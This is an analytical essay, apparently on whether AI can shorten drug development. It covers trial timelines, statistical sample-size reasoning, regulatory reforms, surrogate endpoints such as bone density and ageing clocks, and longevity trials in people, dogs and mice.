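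Researchers should report results separately for new targets that AI chose, since the two views differ most on these. They should also record the year each molecule was designed. If the optimists are right that better tools will reduce failures, drugs designed in 2023 should do better in Phase II than drugs designed in 2019 against similar targets. That comparison could give some indication before any drug designed with the AI of 2026 finishes Phase II.

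## Why do clinical trials take years, and how much can they be shortened?

Rentosertib's Phase III trial will treat each patient for one year, but the main results will come about three years after the first dose. Much of the other two years or so will be spent finding 320 patients and collecting and checking their data. AI might shorten this additional time, but it cannot shorten the year of treatment.

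### Where the time goes

| Part of the calendar | Typical length | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the first application to test a drug in people | More than a year | Safety studies, manufacturing data, paperwork |
| Review of that application in the US | 30 days | Law |
| Opening hospitals and clinics as trial sites | About 7 months | Contracts, ethics approval, training |
| Recruitment | About 16 months | How many patients are eligible, nearby and willing |
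| Treatment and follow-up | 16 weeks for psoriasis, 3 to 5 years for osteoporosis | How fast the disease changes |
| Cleaning and analysing the data | A few months | Data entry, checking, statistics |
| Waits between phases | Months to years | Funding, company decisions, meetings with regulators |

The first figure comes from *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing* (Nguyen, 2026) and covers the time from a company's first meeting with the FDA about its application to the final submission. The figure for opening sites is from a 2017 Tufts University survey, and the recruitment figure is IQVIA's for 2025.

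A company goes through most of these steps at least three times, once for each phase. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that in April 2026 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, complained that companies enter data by hand into several systems, analyse it and package it after every phase. He told reporters that 45% of the time between Phase I and the application for approval is "dead time" spent on administration, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). That would be four and a half years of IQVIA's 10-year median for clinical development, and removing all of it would make development 1.8 times as fast. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, spoke more cautiously of saving 20% to 40%, which would leave six to eight years. Both men were promoting a new programme, so their figures are closer to targets than to measurements.

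Trials have also become more complicated. DiCicco writes in *The clinical trial enterprise* that between 2001 and 2020 the number of outcomes that trials measure rose by 215%, the number of procedures by 140% and the volume of data by almost 600%. DiCicco works for TransCelerate, an organisation that drug companies set up to improve trials. Every extra scan or clinic visit gives patients another reason to decline, so some of the recruitment time comes from how companies design their trials.

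### The dispute over one-year trials

In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials could take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if everyone is confident that a drug works, the company still has to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the outcome.

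Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in older women. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone in much the same way, and results in these rats predict very well which drugs will work in people. As a result, 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough people to break a bone. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development. Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

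Osteoporosis trials are long despite their high success rate. But in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei blamed slow trials on drugs that barely work, so his argument was mainly about the size of a drug's benefit. An osteoporosis drug can be almost certain to pass its trial and still prevent only a modest share of fractures.

Statisticians measure this kind of benefit with the hazard ratio (HR), which is the rate of events such as fractures in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. At an HR of 0.7, treated patients have events at 70% of the usual rate. When the two groups are equal in size, the uncertainty (standard error) in the logarithm of the measured HR is about 2 ÷ √events. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, with the usual 5% limit on false positives, a trial needs the true logarithm to be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors from zero. Rearranging gives

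events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln HR)²

This formula does not include the number of patients, which matters only because more patients produce the required events sooner. The table applies the formula to a trial of 10,000 people, half of them treated, in which 2% of untreated people have an event each year.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Events per year | Wait if everyone starts on the same day | Wait from the first patient if recruitment takes 16 months |
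|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 330 | 170 | 23 months | 31 months |
| 0.5 | 88 | 150 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 0.3 | 29 | 130 | Under 3 months | 9 months |

A stronger drug therefore greatly shortens a trial. In the last two rows, the trial has enough events before recruitment is complete. A company could instead run a smaller trial. One with 2,000 people who all started together would take more than ten years at an HR of 0.7, but only 13 or 14 months at 0.3.

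Safety testing sets a separate minimum on trial length. For drugs that people will take for years for conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidelines call for treating about 1,500 people in total, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. Even a drug with an HR of 0.3 would therefore need about a year of treatment data. Amodei's one year is plausible for the final trial of an extremely effective drug, but not for the whole programme under present rules, because opening sites, earlier trials, analysis and the FDA's review take additional time.

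In the first trial of the cancer drug imatinib, 53 of 54 leukaemia patients on the higher doses had their blood counts return to normal. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it, based on blood and bone marrow results rather than survival. This was much faster than usual but still took about three times as long as Amodei suggests.

Prevention trials are harder to shorten than treatment trials because healthy people cannot show a dramatic recovery. If the annual risk in the table's trial were 1% instead of 2%, testing a drug with an HR of 0.7 would take almost four years, which is typical for osteoporosis trials. Effective drugs also slow later trials by making events rarer. If a drug with an HR of 0.3 became standard treatment, the annual risk would fall from 2% to 0.6%, and a trial of 10,000 people would need about six and a half years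 to show that a new drug prevented 30% of the remaining events.

In the comments that Asimov Press published with Teslo's essay, a reader defending Amodei thinks this underestimates what a superhuman AI could do. The reader argues that it might invent laboratory-grown organs or simulations that forecast results in patients with 99% certainty, and that nobody would insist on 15 years of follow-up if every patient in a trial were healthy within months. The argument about follow-up is right for diseases from which people rarely recover on their own, as imatinib suggests. The argument about organs and simulations assumes that AI can build such models before trials have supplied the human data to check them. Teslo expects AI to need many more small, early trials, in which researchers learn how a drug and a disease behave in people.

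### Trials that need fewer patients

In a traditional trial, researchers fix the number of patients in advance and analyse the results at the end. In an adaptive trial, they check the results at planned points and can stop early, drop a dose or change the number of patients. If they check five times and apply the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%, so they set a stricter threshold for the early checks. A common design with five checks needs about a quarter fewer patients on average than a traditional trial if the drug works as well as hoped.

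Platform trials also need fewer patients, because they test several treatments against one shared control group. Testing four drugs in separate trials takes eight groups of patients, while a platform trial takes five. Researchers can add new drugs later without having to open the sites again.

The best-known platform trial is RECOVERY, which tested treatments for patients hospitalised with Covid-19 in the UK. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and about 100 days later its organisers at Oxford announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on usual care alone, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 22.9% of those on dexamethasone. The effect was modest, with a hazard ratio of about 0.83. Detecting an effect of this size takes about 1,200 deaths by the event formula, and somewhat more in this case because the control group was twice as large as the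 treated group. RECOVERY recorded almost 1,600. In the same months it also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors were using widely, did not help.

RECOVERY was fast because the outcome it measured was common and came within four weeks. The trial was also very simple, with a short consent process, few extra procedures and much of the follow-up taken from health records. Companies could run similarly simple trials in other diseases, but they couldn't make the outcomes as frequent. The head of a company that runs cheaper trials told Teslo that one of its biggest difficulties is persuading sponsors that a cheaper design is acceptable.

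Bayesian designs start with an estimate based on earlier evidence and update it as results come in. If a drug's results in adults are worth as much as data from 100 children, a trial that would have needed 300 children needs only 200. But if children respond differently, the adult data will bias the result. I-SPY 2, an American breast cancer trial that began in 2010, combines all three ideas. It tests several drugs at once, steers new patients towards the drugs that seem to suit their type of tumour, and recommends a drug for Phase III once its calculated chance of success there is high enough. The original design allowed at most 120 patients per drug.

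AI can reduce the size of a trial by forecasting how each patient would have fared without the new drug. The model makes its forecast from measurements taken before treatment. The researchers still assign patients at random, but they compare each outcome with that patient's forecast, which removes some of the natural variation between people. If ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, then

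patients needed = patients needed without forecasts × (1 − ρ²)

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with patients' actual outcomes, a trial needs 9% fewer patients. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, and 0.7 by 49%. Because patients are assigned to treatments at random, a bad forecast loses this reduction but does not bias the result. The European Medicines Agency accepted a version of this method in 2022 for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. Unlearn, the company that developed it, used data from a completed Alzheimer's trial to estimate that it could reduce the total number of patients by about 9% to 15%. At the upper end, that would shorten 16 months of recruitment by two or three months, but each patient would take the drug for just as long.

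The saving almost disappears for rare events. Suppose half the people in the trial of 10,000 have a 1% annual risk of a fracture and the other half have a 3% risk. A model that correctly identified everyone's risk group would explain only about 0.5% of the variation in who breaks a bone in a given year, so the trial could be only about 0.5% smaller. The same model would be much more useful for choosing whom to enrol. If all 10,000 participants had a 3% risk, the 23-month wait at an HR of 0.7 would fall to less than 16 months, though the company would have to screen twice as many people to find them.

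DiCicco also suggests supplementing or replacing control groups with data from earlier trials or ordinary care. This reduces the number of patients a trial needs by more than forecasts do, but the added patients were not randomly assigned. Patients from five years ago may have been sicker or received worse care, and adding more of their records makes the comparison more precise but does not correct for these differences. Historical controls work best for diseases that nearly always take the same course.

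### Recruitment and paperwork

Language models can already draft trial plans, reports and consent forms, and translate them. DiCicco considers this work useful but says it does not address the main bottleneck, which is recruitment. Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, made a similar prediction to Primack and Rychlewski. He expects AI to help with statistics, closing the database and writing submissions, but not with negotiating with hundreds of sites or enrolling patients there.

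Some evidence suggests that AI can help with part of recruitment. In a small test at the US National Institutes of Health, TrialGPT cut the time clinicians needed to match patients to trials by about 40%. But staff also need permission to search the records, and patients must live near a site and agree to take part. Teslo thinks AI could find suitable patients in health data, but expects privacy rules to restrict this. She sees the lack of devices as a bigger obstacle to monitoring patients at home, since wearables can record a pulse but cannot test blood.

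Suppose a trial spends seven months opening sites, 16 recruiting patients, 12 treating the last patient and three analysing the data, or 38 months in total. If AI halved the time needed to open sites and analyse the data, the trial would take 33 months. Halving recruitment time as well would reduce the total to 25 months, almost half of which would be spent treating the last patient.

### What made the Covid-19 vaccines so fast

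Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine on 27 July 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 11 December. The trial enrolled about 43,500 people. By the final analysis, 170 had fallen ill with Covid-19, of whom eight had received the vaccine and 162 the placebo.

This is an HR of about 0.05. If the companies had known in advance that the vaccine was this effective, the event formula would have required only five cases. They planned for 164 so that the trial could detect a much weaker effect. Showing that the vaccine was safe took longer than showing that it worked. The companies announced on 9 November that it was more than 90% effective, but they did not apply for authorization until 20 November because the FDA wanted half the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their second dose.

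COVID-19 vaccine trials also moved quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that cases accumulated within weeks, and many people volunteered. Companies overlapped trial phases and built up manufacturing before they had results, because governments had agreed to buy the vaccines or share the cost. Researchers had also studied related coronaviruses and this type of vaccine for years. With enough money and political will, companies could overlap phases and start manufacturing early for other diseases too, but a disease like Alzheimer's would still take much longer than a few weeks to develop.

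The vaccines also show what a fast trial can miss. If none of n treated people suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in n. With roughly 21,700 people vaccinated, the Pfizer trial could not rule out a harm that affected one person in 7,200. Only after millions of people had received the vaccine did doctors recognise that it occasionally causes inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. The inflammation appears within days, so a trial of the usual length would probably have missed it too, and detecting it required more people. A larger trial would not help detect harms that take years to develop, such as some cancers.

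### Faster permission for early trials

In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. The regulator can inspect or stop a trial but does not repeat the committee's scientific review. In the US, both an ethics committee and the FDA must review a first trial in people. Teslo reports, based on informal conversations with industry leaders, that Australian sites can begin treating patients about twice as fast. The FDA (2026) says that such trials take up to two years in the US and finish much faster in Australia and China. China treats an application as approved if its regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and in 2025 it introduced a 30-day route for some innovative drugs. Chinese hospitals can also run some early trials on the authority of their own committees.

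The FDA's formal review takes only 30 days, so it cannot account for most of the American delay. Preparing the application takes much longer. In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot programme to speed up this stage (Wu, 2026). Companies work with an outside research institution, such as an academic medical centre or a contract research company, which advises on the animal studies, manufacturing and trial plan. These advisers should match the requirements to the actual risk (FDA, 2026). The agency reviews each part of the application as it arrives, so that it can raise problems before they delay the trial. The pilot accepted applications until 30 October, so it has no results yet.

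The pilot is part of a wider set of reforms, which FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) extends from the first application to the final trials. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), FDA also promises clearer rules about what a first application must contain. If these changes halved both the year of preparation and a two-year first trial, they would save 18 months. That would help a small company with little money, but it is only about a seventh of the 11 years of preparation and clinical development. The larger benefit might be indirect, because faster early trials would supply the human data that AI lacks.

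Another FDA programme tries to shorten the waits between trial phases. Companies now finish one trial, analyse it and plan the next, often with a long pause in between. The FDA argues that if regulators could follow results as they came in, this pause could shrink or disappear, and trials could become continuous. The agency has tested the technology on an AstraZeneca trial. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* explains that regulators will at first see only safety and efficacy measures agreed with the company in advance.

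Giving trials permission to start sooner carries risks. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London were given an antibody called TGN1412 within minutes of one another, and all six suffered multiple organ failure. Researchers now usually treat one volunteer first and wait before giving the drug to others, so some of the delay in early trials is there for safety. The regulator had approved the London trial, so a second review does not guarantee safety, but removing one leaves fewer chances to spot a mistake. An institution that helps a company write its application may also be less inclined to criticise it, though in the pilot the FDA still decides whether the trial may start. Watching results continuously creates the same problem as repeated looks in an adaptive trial, because early patterns often turn out to be chance.

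Delay also harms patients if the drug works. A reasonable compromise is to speed up small trials of familiar kinds of drugs and keep the fuller review for unfamiliar ones. Teslo's similar proposal would make notification the default for most small-molecule drugs and involve the FDA more for new gene therapies.

Reform also depends on politics, because legislators, regulators and hospitals have different interests and bear the blame if a patient dies. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) compares medicine to housing, which remains expensive although builders have long known how to build it. Teslo recalls someone from an AI laboratory dismissing this concern at a dinner, arguing that AI would soon be extremely persuasive. Even a very persuasive AI would still have to convince all of these groups.

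### Will AI create a queue for trials?

If discovery speeds up and trials don't, drug candidates will pile up waiting to be tested. In October 2026 Bruce Booth predicted that this would happen over the next three to five years. As Pearlman recounts the argument, AI lets small teams design molecules that once required a large company. But the models work best on targets that scientists already understand, so the new drugs cluster on the same few. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. These programmes compete for animal safety studies, manufacturing and, above all, patients. Booth accepts that patients may benefit if the best of many similar drugs wins, but investors as a group would still lose money on the others.

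Booth compares this with the sequencing of the human genome. In 2001 Lehman Brothers and McKinsey warned in a report that a large number of new, poorly understood targets would raise costs and failure rates, and the industry's productivity then fell. Pearlman points out that knowing a gene exists was never a good reason to aim a drug at it.

Crowding started well before the current AI models. *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025), a post on Booth's blog LifeSciVC, counted over 200 programmes for GLP-1 obesity drugs and more than 300 for one family of cancer drugs. a16z's *Uneven Frontiers*, an essay from the drug developer Formation Bio, reports that the number of candidates roughly doubled while approvals stayed at around 50 a year. Formation Bio's business is built around faster trials, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology* predicts that AI will worsen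 crowding before it improves drug development.

One reply is that companies will use AI to cancel the weakest trials before they start. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) describes companies that simulate a trial in a month or less. One of them, BioinvestGPT, sent Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results came out, and got five of six right. Forecasting results in advance is the right kind of test, but coin tosses would do at least as well 11% of the time.

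Better selection can free only so many trial places. With the average trial sizes and success rates from Sertkaya and colleagues, each approved drug uses about 4,800 patients, counting those in trials of drugs that failed:

- about 400 in Phase I
- about 1,130 in Phase II
- about 3,270 in Phase III, at three trials per drug.

If AI predicted every outcome perfectly and no drug failed, each approval would use about 2,200 patients, so the same number of patients could support 2.2 times as many approvals. If AI only raised the Phase I success rate to 87.5%, each approval would still use almost 4,700 patients.

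More patients could also take part. Fewer than one in ten American adults with cancer join a treatment trial, while the RECOVERY trial enrolled more than a tenth of UK hospital patients with Covid-19. Pearlman argues that more funding does not multiply patients and sites. Funding does not increase the number of people who have a disease, but the share who join a trial depends partly on how many hospitals offer one and how much it asks of patients.

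Other replies put more weight on drug quality. The Century of Biology agrees that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's law, but still expects AI to produce more and better medicines. *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), a post about work at Nimbus on Booth's blog LifeSciVC, also puts better molecules and better decisions ahead of faster discovery.

The event formula supports this, since for the same length of trial, a drug with an HR of 0.5 needs only about 30% as many patients as one with an HR of 0.7. If AI improved Phase III drugs by that much, each approval would use about 2,500 patients instead of 4,800, even if just as many drugs failed. But the hundredth drug against a popular target is unlikely to be much better than the best of the first 99. A company that must show a small advantage over a good existing drug needs a very large trial, so the crowding Booth describes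 would use up patients fastest where they are already scarce.

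## Can treatments for slow diseases and ageing be tested without waiting decades?

Researchers could finish an osteoporosis trial sooner if they measured something that changes early and predicts whether fractures will fall, instead of waiting for bones to break. Clinical endpoints are outcomes that directly reflect how patients feel, function or survive, such as a fracture, a stroke or death. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement that regulators accept as a substitute, such as bone density.

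Companies invest more where such short-term surrogates exist. In the 2015 cancer study that Teslo cites, the FDA relied on them for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money.

### What makes a surrogate valid

Many measurements predict a disease but would be useless as surrogates. People with yellow-stained fingers get lung cancer more often because smoking causes both, and scrubbing their fingers would not protect them. A treatment's effect on an outcome has two parts:

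effect on outcome = (effect on marker × marker's own effect on outcome) + effect by other routes

A valid surrogate marker captures nearly all of a treatment's effect on the outcome. Studies that follow untreated people cannot establish this, because they show only that the marker and the outcome are correlated.

Some heart-rhythm drugs are the classic example of treatments that improved a short-term measure but increased deaths. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if they also have frequent extra heartbeats, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled only patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs apparently triggered deadlier rhythms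 than the extra beats they suppressed.

Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, raised HDL ("good" cholesterol) by 72% and lowered LDL ("bad" cholesterol) by 25%. Pfizer stopped its trial of about 15,000 people in 2006, after 93 deaths on the drug and 59 in the control group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which may explain some of the harm. But evacetrapib, a similar drug with much less effect on blood pressure, more than doubled HDL without preventing heart attacks, so raising HDL probably does little good in itself.

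A more recent failure, of the drug pelacarsen, is harder to explain. Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a fatty particle in the blood whose level is mostly inherited. People born with high levels have more heart attacks, and genetic studies suggested that the particle was a cause. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the level fell by 78.4% within a year on pelacarsen and by 3.2% on placebo. But the hazard ratio for heart attacks, strokes and similar events among the 8,322 patients was 1.02, which means no benefit.

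Cardiologists quoted in HealthDay's *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug to Prevent Heart Attacks* (2026) take the drug's Phase 3 failure as a reminder that a disease marker is not always a cause. European Biotechnology's *Novartis' Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint* leaves open whether lipoprotein(a) is the wrong target or needs to fall further. Lowering it may also help only before the arteries are damaged, since genes act from birth and the trial's patients already had heart disease. The trial took seven years, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). If lipoprotein(a) had been an accepted surrogate, one year would have been enough, and doctors would now be prescribing a drug that probably does not help these patients.

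### Twelve years to qualify bone density

To validate a surrogate, researchers have to compare treatments rather than patients. For each past osteoporosis trial, they calculate how much the drug raised bone density and reduced fractures compared with placebo. If the trials with the largest gains in density also have the largest reductions in fractures, density captures much of the drugs' effect on fractures.

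The SABRE project used 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 patients to test whether bone density can stand in for fractures in trials of osteoporosis drugs, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. In a 2020 analysis of 23 of the trials, differences in hip bone density after two years explained about 73% of the variation in how well drugs prevented spinal fractures, but only about 41% for hip fractures. The surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest gain in density that makes a reduction in fractures almost certain, ranged from 1.42% to 3.18%, depending on the type of fracture. *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials* (2025) extends the approach to trials of other designs and to drugs that work in different ways.

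In December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted the change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint in Phase III trials for women with osteoporosis after menopause. If a new drug raised density by 3 percentage points more than placebo, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 4 points, about 135 women in each group would be enough to show that the gain exceeds 1.42 points. The programme would still need about 1,500 people in total to meet the safety guidelines.

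The saving in time is smaller, because fracture trials take two to five years by the FDA's account and trials using the new endpoint still take two. The main benefit is that more companies can afford to run a trial. Dennis Black, one of SABRE's leaders, said in AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials* that developing new treatments had become "just not feasible" for companies.

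Bone density can still be a misleading guide to fracture risk. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride raised spinal density by 35% over four years, but it did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and fractures elsewhere roughly tripled. Fluoride makes bone denser but also more brittle. A drug with an unfamiliar mechanism could do the same, and a trial with a few hundred women might not reveal it.

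AI could have sped up parts of this work. Teslo suggests that it can find promising markers, analyse data across trials and model how a marker relates to the outcome. Language models are also suited to matching the formats of the 52 datasets. But Teslo attributes most of the 12-year delay to scattered trial data, weak funding for something that every company can use for free, and a slow and opaque regulatory process. SABRE had submitted its full qualification plan by June 2024, according to AOA's *Support for the SABRE Project's Request to Qualify Bone Mineral Density* (2024), and the decision came a year and a half later. AI could not have replaced the trials, in which thousands of women broke bones over several decades, and no such set of trials exists for a disease without effective drugs.

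### Clocks that estimate biological age

No drug has been shown to slow human ageing, so researchers who want a surrogate measure of ageing lack the kind of evidence that SABRE used. Their leading candidates are ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from molecules in blood or tissue.

Epigenetic clocks use DNA methylation, small chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active. The pattern of tags changes with age. A typical clock is a weighted sum:

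predicted age = b₀ + b₁ × m₁ + b₂ × m₂ + …

Each m is the share of DNA copies that carry a tag at one site, and each b is a weight. A computer chooses the weights that best predict the ages of people in a training set, subject to a penalty that removes most sites. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock, trained and tested on about 8,000 samples, kept 353 sites and was typically wrong by less than four years.

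But a clock that predicted everyone's age perfectly would provide no more information than a birth certificate, so later clocks predict something else. GrimAge, from 2019, uses methylation to estimate smoking history and the levels of several blood proteins, then combines these estimates to predict time to death. DunedinPACE estimates how fast a person is ageing, based on two decades of health measurements from about 1,000 New Zealanders born in the same year. Protein clocks work in much the same way. One from 2024 uses 204 proteins measured in UK Biobank volunteers, and people whose protein age exceeded their real age were more likely to develop many chronic diseases and to die.

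The GrimAge clock predicts death fairly well. Each year it reads above a person's actual age is associated with a death rate about 10% higher, so someone who appears five years older than they are has about 1.6 times the usual risk for their age. For comparison, an adult's risk of death rises about 9% with each year of actual age, doubling roughly every eight years.

This evidence doesn't show that a treatment that lowers a person's GrimAge will make them live longer, and no trial has yet shown that for any clock. Trials so far have found small changes, and results often differ between clocks. The CALERIE trial assigned roughly two thirds of its 220 or so adults to cut their calories by a quarter for two years, while the rest ate as usual. The calorie-cutting group managed about half the planned cut, and their DunedinPACE slowed by 2% to 3%, but their GrimAge did not clearly change. In a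 Swiss analysis of 777 older people, omega-3 supplements slowed several clocks by three to four months over three years. An American trial of almost 26,000 people found no effect of omega-3 on deaths, but it was far too small to detect the mortality difference of about 2% that corresponds to three months of age.

Another difficulty is separating slower ageing from treatment of a disease. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) stresses this need, reporting that six protein clocks showed a younger biological age in a trial of rentosertib, Insilico's drug for scarred lungs. Damaged lungs can release proteins that raise a clock's age estimate, so a drug that heals the lungs could lower the estimate even if the rest of the body aged as before.

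Amodei considers reliable biomarkers of ageing perhaps the most important missing tool, and says they must be "non-Goodhart-able". Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. GrimAge, for example, partly reflects the marks that smoking leaves on DNA. A drug that erased those marks would lower a smoker's GrimAge score without repairing the lungs. An AI that searched millions of compounds for the largest effect on GrimAge would quite likely find such drugs.

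Researchers could begin to validate ageing clocks without new trials. Statins, some blood-pressure drugs and the obesity drug semaglutide have reduced deaths in large trials, some of which stored blood. Laboratories could run the clocks on those samples and check whether the treatments that saved the most lives also changed the clock readings the most. AI would help with the analysis, but sponsors would have to release the samples. These drugs mostly prevent heart disease, so a clock that passed this test might still give wrong results for a drug that acts on ageing in some other way.

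### Counting deaths instead

The alternative is to measure survival directly, which can take only a few years if the participants are old. Teslo writes that showing an effect on mortality would mean following large numbers of people for decades, but that applies to trials in middle age. If 10,000 people of about 70 have a 2% annual risk of death, and half of them get a drug that cuts deaths by 20%, the usual event formula requires about 844 deaths to detect the effect. At first about 180 people die each year, 100 without the drug and 80 with it, so the trial takes nearly five years, or closer to four if the risk rises with age in the usual way, as the table assumes.

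| Age at the start | Annual risk of death | Years until 844 deaths among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2% | 4 |
| 60 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 50 | 0.35% | 14 |
| 40 | 0.15% | 22 |

A trial could therefore show that a drug for older people works in about the time a long osteoporosis trial takes. The drug would not need an enormous effect. Cutting the death rate by 20% gives a 70-year-old the death risk of someone about two and a half years younger, which adds roughly two years of life. If the drug cut the death rate by only 10%, the trial would need about 3,800 deaths and 13 years.

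The calculation also assumes that the drug works in full from the first day. A drug that slows ageing would lower the death rate only gradually. If it halved the speed of ageing from the age of 70, the risk of death would double every 16 years instead of every eight. After one year the death rate would be only 4% lower than without the drug, and after five years about 20% lower. The same trial would need about seven years to detect even an effect this large. If a drug instead repaired existing damage, its benefit could appear much sooner.

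A trial in 70-year-olds provides little evidence about treatment that begins at 40. A drug might work only before damage accumulates, or might do harm after 20 years of use. Doctors could prescribe it to younger people based on results in older ones, but they would be guessing about most of the benefit and much of the risk.

### Metformin, dogs and mice

Trials can finish sooner if they count more kinds of event. TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) would give metformin, a diabetes drug, or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes, over about six years. Its main outcome combines death with the first heart attack, stroke, cancer, dementia or other major disease of old age. At a 2% annual risk of death, 3,000 people would produce only 300 to 400 deaths, too few to detect a 20% reduction reliably. Counting diseases as well makes a trial of this size workable. The combined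 outcome also tests whether one drug can delay several diseases at once, as slowing ageing should.

TAME's planners discussed the trial's design with the FDA in 2015, but ten years later they still lacked the money to start. The trial would cost tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for a drug trial, but metformin's patents have expired, so no company would profit if it succeeded. The case for metformin has also weakened. A British study from 2014 found that diabetics who took it outlived people without diabetes, but Danish researchers could not reproduce this result in 2022. TAME may now be more useful for testing the trial design than for testing metformin.

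Another way to shorten the wait is to study animals with shorter lives. Loyal, an American company, is testing a daily pill called LOY-002 in 1,300 pet dogs aged at least ten, at 70 veterinary clinics. Neither owners nor vets know which dogs get the placebo. If a quarter of untreated dogs died each year and the drug cut deaths by 20%, 1,300 dogs would produce about 840 deaths in four years, as many as the trial of 10,000 people.

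The first dog received the pill in December 2023, and enrolment was complete by early 2026, according to Veterinary Practice News' *$100M raised to advance canine longevity drug toward FDA review*. Loyal may be able to sell the drug before the trial ends. The FDA offers conditional approval for some animal drugs that are safe and have a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness", and it has accepted the company's evidence on both points. Loyal still has to complete the manufacturing part, which it once expected to finish by the end of 2025. It now expects the review in 2027 (dvm360, 2026). Full approval still depends on whether the treated dogs live longer.

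Success in a dog trial would be strong evidence that a pill can extend life in a large mammal that lives among people and dies of natural diseases. But dogs rarely get the clogged arteries that kill so many people, so the benefit might not carry over to humans.

Lifespan trials are faster still in mice. Since the early 2000s, the Interventions Testing Program of the US National Institute on Aging has tested whether drugs extend the lives of genetically varied mice at three laboratories. Its best-known success is rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system. In 2009 the programme reported that rapamycin prolonged life even when mice first received it at 20 months, roughly equivalent to a human age of 60. In later studies, higher doses raised median lifespan by about a quarter. Metformin alone did not significantly extend lifespan. However, most laboratory mice die of cancer and rapamycin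 slows tumours, so part of its effect may come from treating cancer rather than slowing ageing. Nobody knows how many years it would add in people, if any.

### Partial reprogramming reaches patients

One ambitious approach to ageing tries to make old cells young again. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A fully reset cell loses its specialised function and can form tumours. Partial reprogramming uses some of these genes for a limited time, in the hope that the cell regains its youthful function but remains the same type of cell.

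Life Biosciences (2026), a company in Boston, has begun the first trial of this approach in people. Its treatment, ER-100, uses a virus to carry three of the four genes into the eye, where they should act on the nerve cells that glaucoma destroys. Patients take the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks, and the genes are active only during that time. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that a man in his early 70s received an injection in his left eye in April 2026. The trial should eventually include about 18 people aged 40 to 85, according to FindATrial's *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*.

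In October the company presented results for the first three glaucoma patients (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). After 56 days none had a serious side effect. In two of them, at least 28% of the points in a visual field test had improved by more than 4 decibels, according to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*. The safety board recommended tripling the dose.

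These results provide very little evidence about whether the treatment works. The trial has no control group, and people often do better on visual field tests with practice. Zero serious side effects in three patients is also compatible with a true rate of up to 63%, and any tumours might take years to appear. But the trial does illustrate how to test a theory of ageing quickly, by applying it to a disease whose symptoms can change within months. If ER-100 restores sight in a controlled trial, that would support the theory that some effects of age are reversible. It would not show that treating the whole body is safe or extends life.

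### Why curing one disease adds few years

As Benjamin Jones noted, the diseases that remain limit how much a cure for one of them can extend life. To see by how much, suppose each disease adds its own share to the risk of death, and a cure removes that share at every age. If risk doubles every eight years, the cure makes people's risk equal to that of someone younger by

years = 8 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share of deaths removed))

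| Share of deaths removed | Equivalent to being younger by |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 years |
| 33% | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 8 years |
| 75% | 16 years |
| 90% | 27 years |

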